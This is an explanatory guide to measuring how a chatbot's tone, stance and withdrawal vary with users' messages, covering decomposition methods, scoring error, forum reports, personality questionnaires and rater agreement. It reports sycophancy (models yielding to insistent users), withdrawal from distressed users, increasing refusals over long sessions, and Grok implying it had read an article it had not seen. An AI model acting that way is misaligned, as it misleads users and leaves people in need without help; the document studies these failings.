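# Measuring how a chatbot's tone and stance vary with what users say to it

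## What tone, stance and withdrawal are, and what can make them appear to shift

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. The model generates each reply anew, so one user of a chatbot may get a warm reply, another a blunt one, and a third little more than a helpline number. The same person may also notice a difference from one month to the next.

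Researchers measure these differences partly because they can do harm. A chatbot that gives way to the most insistent users will confirm people's mistakes, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that disengages when a user is in distress may leave that person without help. The differences are hard to measure because users' messages shape the replies. If a chatbot seems colder this month, its developer may have changed it, or its users may be writing about different things.

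### Four terms

Tone is the manner of a reply, such as warm or cold, formal or casual, as distinct from its content. Stance is the position a reply takes towards a claim or a user, and how firm that position is. Sun and Wang (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* between stance, which is what the model says, and "demeanor", which is how the model says it.

Tone and stance can vary independently. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for chatbots under social pressure, describes a user who insists that the earth is flat and adds that their peers have just humiliated them for believing it. The table shows four invented replies to such a message.

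| | Firm stance | Yielding stance |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | "I'm sorry they laughed at you. That must have hurt. The earth is round, though, and I can show you how we know." | "I'm sorry they laughed at you. You're thinking for yourself, and you may well be right about this." |
| Cold tone | "The earth is round. Satellite images and time zones confirm it." | "Fine. The earth is flat, then." |

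The warm, yielding reply is the familiar form of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues call the cold, firm reply the "paternalism trap". It gets the facts right but ignores what the user disclosed, so it would pass a test that counted only agreement with false claims.

Assertiveness is how firmly a reply states, defends or challenges a claim. "The earth is round" and "most scientists would say the earth is round" express the same position with different assertiveness. Assertiveness is easy to confuse with tone. *StanceBench* (2026), a benchmark for rating recorded speech, scores warmth, politeness and assertiveness separately, and notes that an assertive delivery can reflect either confident guidance or aggression. It also groups all three under "interpersonal stance", so it helps to check what an author means by "stance" before comparing results.

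Withdrawal is a reduction in engagement, such as refusing, deflecting, referring the user elsewhere, asking fewer questions or ending the chat. Some of these can be seen in a single reply, but a fall in the number of questions can be seen only across many replies. A reply can be warm and still withdraw ("I'm so sorry, please talk to someone you trust about this"). A reply that argues with the user is still engaged, so disagreement doesn't count as withdrawal.

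Published categories do not always reflect that last distinction. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 and with two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They began with a single category for boundary-setting, pushback and referral to outside help, and later relabelled the replies in it. On GPT-4.1, 54% of those replies were referrals, 28% set boundaries and 17% pushed back. Pushback made up 64% of the category on Character.AI and 54% on Replika. A high count in the original category would therefore have meant mostly withdrawal on GPT-4.1 but mostly pushback on the companion apps.

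A chatbot's tone can also affect how people judge its stance. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, which either praised them or stayed neutral, and either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view. When the chatbot gave praise, participants rated it as more authentic if it kept its balanced view (4.03 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale). When its tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic if it moved towards their opinion (4.09 against 3.71). The gaps are modest, but they suggest that a change of stance may arouse less suspicion when the tone is plain.

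### How a chatbot produces a reply

When a user sends a message, the product's software combines it with other text before passing it to the model. The combined text usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is usually hidden from the user. The conversation so far comes next, then the new message. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) explains that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole conversation every time. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the oldest part drops out. Product "memory" features mostly work the same way, with the software storing notes about the user outside the model and inserting them into the text later.

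Some products also have a router, software that decides which model answers each message. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and this repeats until the reply is complete. An operator can change how often less probable words are drawn with a setting called temperature. Because the words are drawn at random, identical text can produce different replies.

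A change to the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters can alter the reply to the same words. Sun and Wang's four chatbots all used GPT-4o with the same temperature and reference material, and differed only in their hidden instructions. One set told the model to use praise such as "That's an excellent point!", and another told it to avoid praise and emotion. A person outside the company sees only the combined result, and generally cannot tell from one reply which part produced it.

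### Differences between messages and changes over time

People who say that a chatbot "has changed" may mean either that it replies differently to different input types or that it now replies differently to the same input type than it used to. An input type is a category of user message that the researcher defines before examining the replies.

Suppose someone asks for help with spreadsheets in March and writes about a bereavement in April. The April replies contain fewer instructions and a suggestion to see a counsellor. The user has noticed a real difference, but it is between replies to two types of input. The chatbot might have sent the same replies to a bereaved person in March.

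A map of the response policy makes it easier to keep the questions apart. The policy is the probability of each kind of reply, a, given the input type, s (the type of the user's message), for one deployed system in one period. Chu and colleagues write it as π(a|s). The map below uses invented figures and only two input types.

| Input type | Share of messages | Advice or information | Follow-up question | Comfort | Pushback | Withdrawal |
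|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical question | 80% | 85% | 9% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Disclosure of distress | 20% | 30% | 24% | 26% | 8% | 12% |
| All messages | 100% | 74% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The five columns of replies add up to 100% in each row. Comparing the practical row with the distress row shows how replies differ between input types. To find out whether the response policy has changed, a researcher must compare the distress row with the distress row in a second map from another period. Users and headline writers tend to notice the bottom row, which depends on each input type's share of messages as well as on the policy.

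Real maps are larger; Chu and colleagues' map has 35 cells. It crosses five input types (distress with an outside cause, distress from within, requests for help, statements of belief, and everything else) with seven kinds of reply. Even with about 47,000 turns of conversation, some cells had few examples, because two-thirds of the users' messages fell under "everything else" and 2.2% were statements of belief. Finer categories would have left even fewer examples in each cell, and the human annotators agreed less often when the team tried them.

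### Splitting a change into mix and policy

The overall rate of a kind of reply is the rate for each input type, weighted by how common that type is. If p(s) is the share of messages of type s, then

R(a) = Σ p(s) × π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all input types. For withdrawal in the map above, this gives 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 12% = 1.6% + 2.4% = 4%.

Now suppose the overall rate of withdrawal rises to 6%. The cause could be a mix change, which is a change in how often each input type occurs. If the messages become 60% practical and 40% distressed while the chatbot behaves exactly as before, the rate is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 6%. The cause could also be a policy change, which is a change in how the chatbot replies to the same input type. If the mix stays at 80/20 and the chatbot withdraws from 22% of distressed messages instead of 12%, the rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 22% = 6%. Because the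 overall rate is the same in both cases, nobody can tell from it alone which change occurred.

Demographers met the same problem with death rates. One town may have more deaths than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Evelyn Kitagawa, of the University of Chicago, published a method for separating the two in 1955, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its formula. Applied to a chatbot in periods 1 and 2, it splits the change in R(a) into two sums:

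Mix part = Σ [p₂(s) − p₁(s)] × [π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s)] / 2

Policy part = Σ [π₂(a|s) − π₁(a|s)] × [p₁(s) + p₂(s)] / 2

The mix part multiplies each change in the share of messages by the average of the old and new reply rates. The policy part multiplies each change in a reply rate by the average of the old and new shares. The two parts add up exactly to the total change. The next table applies the formula to several cases, all with a 2% rate of withdrawal from practical messages.

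| Case | Distressed share of messages | Withdrawal when distressed | Overall withdrawal | Mix part (points) | Policy part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 12% | 4% | | |
| More distressed messages | 40% | 12% | 6% | +2 | 0 |
| More withdrawal from distress | 20% | 22% | 6% | 0 | +2 |
| Both at once | 40% | 22% | 10% | +3 | +3 |
| Fewer distressed messages, more withdrawal | 10% | 22% | 4% | −1.5 | +1.5 |

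When both changes happen at once, the total rises by six points. Each change alone would have added two, and the other two arise because the higher rate also applies to the extra distressed messages. Kitagawa also offered a three-component version that reports this interaction separately, while the version with averages splits it equally between mix and policy. The last case matters most to anyone who monitors a chatbot by its overall rate, because that rate stays the same even though the chatbot withdraws from nearly twice as large a share of distressed messages as before.

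*Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* points out that the method works whenever a quantity is a product of two others, one of them generally a composition, so a researcher could also use it to split a change in an average warmth score. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that because the method needs only the proportions, it can be applied without disclosing individual records, which is useful when the records are private conversations.

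Chu and colleagues ran a related check on data from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The share of its replies that asked a follow-up question fell by 6.2 percentage points. When they recalculated the weekly rates with the mix of user messages fixed at its week-1 values, the fall was 6.3 points, so changes in the mix explain practically none of it.

This does not prove that the system responded differently to the same messages, because the policy part is a remainder that includes everything the input types fail to record. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which uses a later regression version of the method, likewise notes that its "unexplained" component includes the contribution of unobserved factors. Take the case above, in which withdrawal from distressed messages rises from 12% to 22%. Suppose that the chatbot always withdraws from 2% of mildly distressed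 messages and 52% of severely distressed ones. If severe messages grow from 20% to 40% of the distressed group, the group's withdrawal rate rises from 12% to 22%. The formula would count this as a policy change, but a researcher who had separated mild from severe distress would have found a mix change. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the depth of users' disclosures may have drifted in this way within their categories. They could measure only one such drift, a small rise in hints of vulnerability among ordinary messages, and it would tend to hide the decline in questions.

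### Other sources of an apparent shift

Apart from the mix of messages, four things can make a chatbot's tone, stance or withdrawal appear to shift: scoring error, sampling noise, accumulated context, and a different model or system prompt behind the same product name.

Scoring error arises because a person or, more often, a judge model (a language model that labels or scores replies) has to classify each reply. The judge model that Chu and colleagues used found only about a third of the replies that human annotators had put under boundary, pushback or referral. If a judge model misses the same fraction everywhere, the measured rate is wrong but still shows the trend. If the fraction varies, the trend can be wrong too. Suppose a chatbot withdraws from 12% of distressed messages and the judge model detects one in three of those withdrawals, giving a measured rate of 4%. If an update makes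 the refusals blunter but no more frequent, and the judge model then detects two in three, the measured rate doubles to 8% even though only the tone has changed. Using a second judge model gives some protection. In the GPT-4.1 conversations, two judge models gave very different rates for the boundary, pushback and referral category, but both showed an increase, from 0.97% of replies in week 1 to 2.50% in week 4 with one and from 2.9% to 6.0% with the other.

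Sampling noise comes from the randomness in how a chatbot chooses words and from which messages a researcher happens to collect. With 100 distressed messages a month and a true withdrawal rate of 12%, the measured rates for two months can differ by as much as nine percentage points when nothing has changed. Researchers therefore try to establish the noise floor, which is the difference between two samples from an unchanged system given the same inputs.

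As context accumulates, the same message arrives with different text in front of it. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply, once the simulated user had begun to press. Chu and colleagues could predict the kind of reply better from the chatbot's previous reply and the user's current message than from the current message alone; the most likely guess was right 5 to 18 percentage points more often. Their four-week study also gave GPT-4.1 a memory of earlier sessions, so the text around a message in week 4 differed from that in week 1. A response policy, in the sense of the map from messages to replies, can therefore change without any action by the developer. Sending the message in a new chat with memory switched off helps to separate the effect of context from that of a developer's update.

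Finally, parts of a product may change while its name stays the same. Sun and Wang recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the system "overly flattering or agreeable". Tone and stance can also change without a new model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told it to put accuracy first. Its rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, and its failures to acknowledge users' feelings properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, so one hidden instruction had changed both stance and tone. A router can produce a similar effect within a day if it sends emotional messages to one model and practical ones to another. These changes in what users receive are real, but they do not show that the underlying model has changed.

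### When a difference is a fault

A measured difference is not in itself a fault. People adapt to each other and expect some adaptation in return, so a chatbot that responded in the same way whatever users said would be rather poor at conversation. Natangelo treats adaptation as natural if the context motivates it and the speaker signals it openly. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), which tested several ways of making models warmer, favours a tone that adapts to users' needs while the content stays correct, honest and safe.

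A researcher needs a standard besides the measurement to call a difference a fault, because the same shift towards the user's view can be right in one case and wrong in another. Pulipaka and colleagues supply a standard for stance, using the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team lead merely insists, the chatbot should keep its view that nothing proves intent. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot should change its view, and they count refusing to as a failure.

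The standard for withdrawal is harder to settle. Chu and colleagues regard the decline in follow-up questions as a shortfall, arguing that questions help a distressed person work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. They also state that their findings do not judge whether any individual response was appropriate. That caution is sensible because their labelling rules place any reply that suggests a crisis line in the category of boundary, pushback and referral, whatever else it contains. A reply that gives the number and ends the conversation therefore receives the same label as one that gives the number and keeps talking.

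## Users' reports and models' descriptions of themselves

Most claims that a chatbot has changed begin with a user noticing something odd in a conversation and posting about it on a forum. Other claims rest on chatbots' descriptions of themselves, which researchers collect with personality questionnaires and users get by asking a chatbot why its tone has become colder. Both kinds of evidence are easy to collect, but neither measures the response policy directly.

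### What users report

*What Changes When an LLM Is Lightly Constrained*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is an unusually careful report. Every week, its author asks a model the same 30 economics questions, once without restrictions and once with a constraint on length. The author then compares the two answers to each question, using the number of words and the number of hedging expressions as rough measures of their manner. The post gives no numerical results, and its author asks whether the measures capture anything stable.

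Because the questions never vary, a difference between the two answers cannot come from a change in the mix of questions, but it can come from sampling noise. Each question gets one answer per condition each week, so the comparison includes whatever variation two runs of the same question would show. Asking the unrestricted question twice would have measured that variation. Scoring error is also a risk, because shorter answers have less room for hedges. If a 400-word answer contains eight hedges and a 100-word answer contains two, the count falls by six although the model hedges just as often per word. The post doesn't name the model, so readers cannot check whether a difference between weeks coincided with an update.

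*Patterns of Conversational Inertia Across Models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains of a tone that would not change. In a conversation with GPT-5.2, the author said they were "just chatting", but the model began to analyse the conversation and suggested that they were testing its behaviour. When the author remarked that it sounded "very templated", the model agreed, picked out its own stock phrases and then offered a menu of ways to continue. By the author's count, the model eventually made 13 "if you want" offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave advice the author had not asked for, and the post concludes that the habit is a systemic result of how developers train current models.

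Accumulated context is a strong alternative explanation. GPT-5.2 produced each reply from text that included its earlier templated replies and every remark about templates, so the conversation itself may have kept the style going. The other three chatbots do not show which explanation is right, because each saw different material. Gemini's included the author's labels for the behaviour, which it then applied to itself. The author also chose the examples after the conversation and was the only person to judge them. One reader objected that it was unclear what the post was testing or how. The author answered that anyone who watches a leading model in a typical session will see the same failures, but this does not specify how often they occur or what would count as a session without them.

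Another common complaint is that, over several hours, the chatbot seems to hedge more and more and declines requests it accepted at the start. Accumulated context, a move by the user to more sensitive subjects, and a router that sends those subjects to a more cautious model could together produce this apparent shift. To check the role of context, the user can send one of the late messages several times, each in a new chat without memory. If the replies hedge just as much, the long session was not needed to produce the hedging. If they hedge less, the earlier text probably contributed.

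None of this means that the users are wrong about what they saw. The difficulty is that a report of this kind usually lacks four things:

- a comparison condition, such as the same message in a new chat;
- repeated runs, which would show how much the replies vary anyway;
- a rule, fixed in advance, for which conversations to include;
- scoring by someone who does not know which replies are supposed to be the cold ones.

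The forum study of economics questions has the first and part of the third, which puts it well ahead of most.

The lack of a selection rule is most misleading when people count reports. Suppose that 100,000 people each hold ten chats in a month, and that one chat in 1,000 turns cold by chance. The system would then produce 1,000 cold chats a month without having changed. Users could fill a forum with accurate reports of them, while few would post to say that a chat was as friendly as usual.

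Forum reports are much better at suggesting what to test. The complaint about templates, for instance, implies that after a user objects to offers of further help, the next reply will still contain one. A researcher could count such offers in 100 new chats with the objection and 100 without it. Users also talk to a product every day about subjects no tester has thought of, so they may be the first to notice an unannounced change, as with complaints about hidden switching between models.

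### Questionnaires put to the model

Personality questionnaires seem more controlled than forum reports, because every model answers the same items and the researcher can repeat them. The most common ones measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion). The model rates how well each statement in a list describes it, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait.

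A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* used this method to test whether a chatbot's profile depends on the language of the conversation. According to Digital Trends, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the 60-statement Big Five Inventory-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each chatbot answered in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat also in French, with 30 runs per language. The answers were mostly stable and flattering, and the chatbots rated themselves as highly cooperative and dependable, with very little negative emotion. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.83 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin.

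Differences of that size hardly matter. The inventory has 12 statements for each trait, according to *Personality profiles and coaching leadership preferences among Chinese female basketball players*, which used the Chinese version. A gap of 0.07 in the average is therefore 0.84 of a point in total, or less than one step on a single statement.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o took a Big Five questionnaire 20 times and averaged 4.68 for openness, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.25. The human comparison group averaged 3.98, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The language gap of 0.07 is thus about a tenth of the standard deviation among people, and a tenth of the difference between GPT-4o and the average person. If the runs in the language study varied as much as these did, there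 would be more than a one-in-four chance that two sets of 30 runs in the same language differed by at least 0.07. If they varied less, the gap may be real, but it would still be tiny.

Other traits may shift more. Gemini's answers, for example, showed higher conscientiousness and less negative emotion in Mandarin, but the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of training data, model design or how each model interpreted the translated statements. In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of translation in experiments with GPT-4o and a different questionnaire. They found weak but statistically significant variation between languages and attributed part of it to the language switch itself. Amidei warned in *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the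 language used*, a release from his university, UOC, that without further validation such scores are not exact measures and cannot be compared directly with human scores.

Models can answer quite consistently. Körner, Osterholz and Egloff, whose work appears in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality*, compared the self-descriptions of seven models with those of 70 people. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية*, a retest one day later gave a correlation of 0.88 for the Big Five scores. That is about as high as is usual for people. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), however, only one chatbot was retested. An earlier study from the University of Novi Sad, summarised in Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities*,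 also found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less consistent over time than GPT-4o and Llama 3.

A model's answers to a questionnaire can be consistent without matching what it writes elsewhere. The Mainz researchers also had each model write ten short descriptions of itself, which human and machine raters scored for personality. The models differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in these ratings, so comparing them by questionnaire alone would have suggested larger differences in their writing than the raters found.

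### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Researchers disagree about how far questionnaires can be trusted. A Cambridge team tested 18 models and compared their scores with how they behaved in other tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes the result as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots, and reports that the traits can be measured reliably and shaped precisely. But *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, includes a warning against blindly trusting questionnaires developed for people.

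Later results support that warning. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 12 language models that had been further trained to act as assistants, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy test, each model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again preceded by a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking, social bias and honesty. Each model produced 27 outputs per item, from three runs at each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

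Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached 82% and was the only one clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose so sharply that the persona could be detected from the scores alone. It could barely be detected from their sycophantic behaviour, where its effects were small and varied with its wording. An operator who used a questionnaire to check such an instruction would conclude that it had worked, even though the model gave way to users about as often as before.

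This comparison may have been unfair to the models, since broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the same team, addressed this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact task that followed. For instance, a model rated whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. The questionnaire came either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one, and each model went through about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire wording.

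The table shows their main results. The first two columns of figures give the correlation between what a model reported and what it did. The last two show how well its reports matched between the two arrangements, and how well its behaviour did.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
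| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted sycophancy about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. Answers to the Big Five questions predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the specific questions no longer predicted sycophancy. The models still described themselves fairly similarly, but how readily they yielded after the questionnaire was unrelated to how readily they yielded without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behaviour, in that a model tends to follow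 a policy it has just rated, even when nobody asks it to.

This result is a problem for measuring how a chatbot's stance varies between users, because users' messages don't normally follow a questionnaire. The link between self-reports and behavior held up better for honesty, and Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive link overall when the conversations were separate, so self-reports have some value. But the other nine models showed no positive link, and a researcher cannot know in advance whether a new model will show one. On implicit bias, the link was stable but reversed. The more firmly a model stated that it would sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was.

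Neither study measured warmth, so their evidence about tone is indirect. Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might behave differently.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personality Without Persons* that personality inventories written for humans produce misleading descriptions of models, and they call for tests built for models from the start instead. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder* describes one attempt, an 8,000-question test called TRAIT. Each question presents a scenario and asks the model to choose among four responses. The questions are new, so they cannot have been in the models' training data. Choosing a response is closer to behaviour than rating oneself, but it still differs from writing a reply to a distressed or angry user.

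### Asking the chatbot why its tone changed

A user who finds a chatbot cold may ask it why. The answer is another generated reply, not a measurement, though it often sounds like a diagnosis. The model's input does not normally include the probabilities behind the earlier replies, a record of a router's decisions, or the replies that last month's version would have given. The model may mention a hidden instruction correctly, but the user cannot tell a real instruction from an invented one.

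The question "Why have you become so cold?" also assumes that a change took place, and a model that tends to agree with users may explain a change that never happened. The forum post about templates describes a similar case. Its author showed Grok a single message about the article and asked whether such work would interest other people. Grok discussed the need for reproducible experiments and transparent methods, and admitted only when challenged that it had not seen the article.

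Asking a chatbot about its tone can also change how it responds. If it replies that it was too formal and will be warmer, its next few messages may well be warmer, just as a questionnaire still in view influenced the models in the sycophancy test. Anyone who wants to see how it normally responds should collect the replies before raising the subject, or start a new chat.

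## How replies are scored

After collecting the replies, a researcher has to give each one a numerical score. One reader's impression that a reply is cold becomes usable data when other people, working separately from the same instructions, would record the same thing.

### From a reply to a number

The researcher first chooses a construct, the property to measure, such as warmth, assertiveness or referral. "Coldness" is too vague a construct because it might mean few kind words, a short answer or a refusal to help, and an update to the chatbot could change any of these without changing the others.

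The next step is to write a codebook, a document that defines each label and gives rules for doubtful cases. An entry for referral might read:

- Definition: the reply directs the user to a person or service outside the chat.
- Count: "Your doctor could check that", or a helpline number.
- Do not count: a link that only supports a fact.
- If the reply also answers the question, record that separately.

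Two or more people then label the same sample of replies, ideally without knowing which model or month each reply came from. If they disagree, they revise the codebook and label a fresh sample. Once they agree well enough, the researcher has software label the rest and checks some of its labels against human labels.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has built a tool called Anthropic Insights to label conversations at scale. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The tool then tallies the numeric and multiple-choice answers. The labels are comparable because the questions are the same for every conversation, but checking whether they are right requires comparing them with people's labels.

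### Measuring agreement

When one label is much more common than the other, the percentage of replies on which two people agree is a poor measure of how reliable their labels are.

| | Second person: withdrawal | Second person: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: withdrawal | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First person: none | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But they would also agree on most replies if each of them handed out the same number of labels at random, because "none" is so common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

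κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both people would choose "withdrawal" for 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of replies and "none" for 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, so p_e is 0.804. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate". Kappa is low here because at least one person saw withdrawal in 16 replies, but both saw it in only six.

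Very different percentages of agreement can give nearly the same kappa. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one or called a tie. They agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.48 because they used the three labels more evenly.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a judge model with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. A judge that matched people on 85% of the pairs had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone would explain that gap only if it produced about 71% agreement, so it is probably not the whole reason. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so it overstates agreement for a judge that handles ties badly.

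### Four instruments on one reply

Suppose a user writes that their mother died three weeks ago and that they can't sleep. The chatbot replies:

"I'm so sorry. Losing your mum is terrible, and the pain can make the nights very hard. It might help to talk to a friend or your doctor. Would you like to tell me about her?"

Most readers would call this reply kind. The table shows what four kinds of instrument would probably make of it.

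| Instrument | How it works | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Word list: sentiment | Adds up values for positive and negative words | Negative |
| Word list: hedges | Counts words such as "can", "might" and "would" | Three hedges |
| Trained classifier: politeness | Predicts how polite people would find the text | Polite |
| Trained classifier: stance | Predicts whether the text supports or opposes a given claim | Neutral |
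| Human ratings | People rate warmth and dominance on numerical scales | Warm, not dominant |
| Judge model | Applies a written codebook to the text | Warm, with a referral and a question |

A simple sentiment list might give every positive word +1 and every negative word −1. In a reply to a bereaved user, "sorry", "losing", "terrible", "loss", "pain" and "hard" count as negative and "help", "friend" and "like" as positive, so the total is −3. The negative words describe the bereavement, but the score counts them as part of the reply's tone. VADER, a popular sentiment tool, gives words graded values, adjusts for features such as negation, and reports a score from −1 to +1. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) reports the share of words in categories such as sadness and anger. Neither tool distinguishes the user's feelings from the chatbot's tone.

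This matters most in conversations that call for warmth. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) compared GPT-4-Turbo's replies with those of people in online communities. The model's replies scored 74% higher for sadness and 90% lower for anger. The study suggests that the model may simply have been more neutral or supportive, but someone who took the sadness score as a measure of tone would call it gloomy.

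Hedge counts have a similar weakness. In the sample reply, "would" makes a question polite, and "can" and "might" do not soften any disputed claim, so the count of three hedges is almost no evidence of how assertive the reply is. Hedge counts work better when all the replies answer the same factual question, because a hedge then usually qualifies the answer.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can use combinations of words as well as single ones. It may be less reliable on text that differs from those examples. A politeness classifier trained on requests between colleagues would probably give a high score to "Sorry, I can't discuss that. Would you like to talk about something else?" That score might be a fair measure of politeness, but a researcher who used it to detect engagement would miss that the chatbot had withdrawn from the topic. A stance classifier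 needs a claim to assess, and this reply contains nothing to support or oppose.

Human raters can judge the manner of a reply more directly. Many psychologists describe interpersonal behaviour with the interpersonal circumplex, a circle with one axis running from cold to warm and another from submissive to dominant. The sample reply might receive 6 out of 7 for warmth and 3 for dominance. A list of orders about bedtimes and caffeine would score lower on warmth and higher on dominance. Dominance overlaps with assertiveness, but it also covers control of the conversation, so a reply can be dominant without defending any claim.

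People's ratings are slow to collect. In *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI*, two physicians for each of six languages scored 504 chatbot replies on five scales, for a total of 5,040 scores. The raters did not know which chatbot had written each reply, but a reply's length can still influence them. Quartz (2026) describes a well-known comparison in which a chatbot scored higher than physicians on empathy. The physicians wrote a median of 52 words and the chatbot 211, and Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage to that difference. The comparison cannot show whether the chatbot would still have scored higher with 52 words. To find out, a researcher could ask for replies of equal length or compare ratings among replies of similar length.

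A judge model is the most flexible of the four methods because it can apply the human raters' codebook to the whole exchange. For example, it can identify that "terrible" describes a death. Its errors need more explanation than a word list's because they are harder to see.

### Sentiment and warmth in 1,320 health replies

An audit from the University of Augsburg shows how much results can depend on the instrument used. For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) collected 1,320 replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-5.2-thinking to questions on 11 health topics. Half of the questions mentioned a social media influencer. GPT-4o's VADER scores were 0.20 above the overall average, and those of GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid model, were 0.22 below it. Scherr describes GPT-4o as emotionally warm and the paid model as colder.

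The difference in VADER scores is probably real. Scherr estimated the statistical power for sentiment at only 0.40 and therefore urges caution. But all three models answered the same questions, so differences between topics largely cancel when the models are compared. The two gaps are also about ten times their standard errors.

It is much less certain whether the scores measure warmth. The audit reports no human ratings of warmth, and differences between health topics accounted for about 38% of the variation in VADER scores. This would be expected if the scores partly reflect the topic, since a helpful reply about chronic pain has to use negative words such as "pain". Reply length may also affect the scores. GPT-4o's replies averaged 227 words and GPT-5.2-thinking's averaged 423, and within a topic, longer replies had somewhat lower sentiment scores (a correlation of −0.24). Longer replies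 may say more about symptoms and risks, which would lower their scores without making them less warm.

Human raters could settle the question by scoring a sample of replies from every topic for warmth. If VADER's scores rose with theirs within each topic, the audit's conclusion would be much stronger. Until then, the audit shows only that the paid model's replies contained a less positive mix of words.

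The audit also shows how a classifier can fail. It used a "zero-shot" classifier, which scores a text against the name of a label without training on examples of that label. The classifier scored every reply for six kinds of bias, including length, gender and religion. The average score for religion bias was 0.65 out of 1, even though the replies were about subjects such as acne and sleep. Within topics, the six scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.98, while the score for length bias correlated with the actual length of the reply at only 0.03. The six scores therefore seem to measure more or less the same thing. Scherr says that the scores do not confirm actual bias and recommends having people check them.

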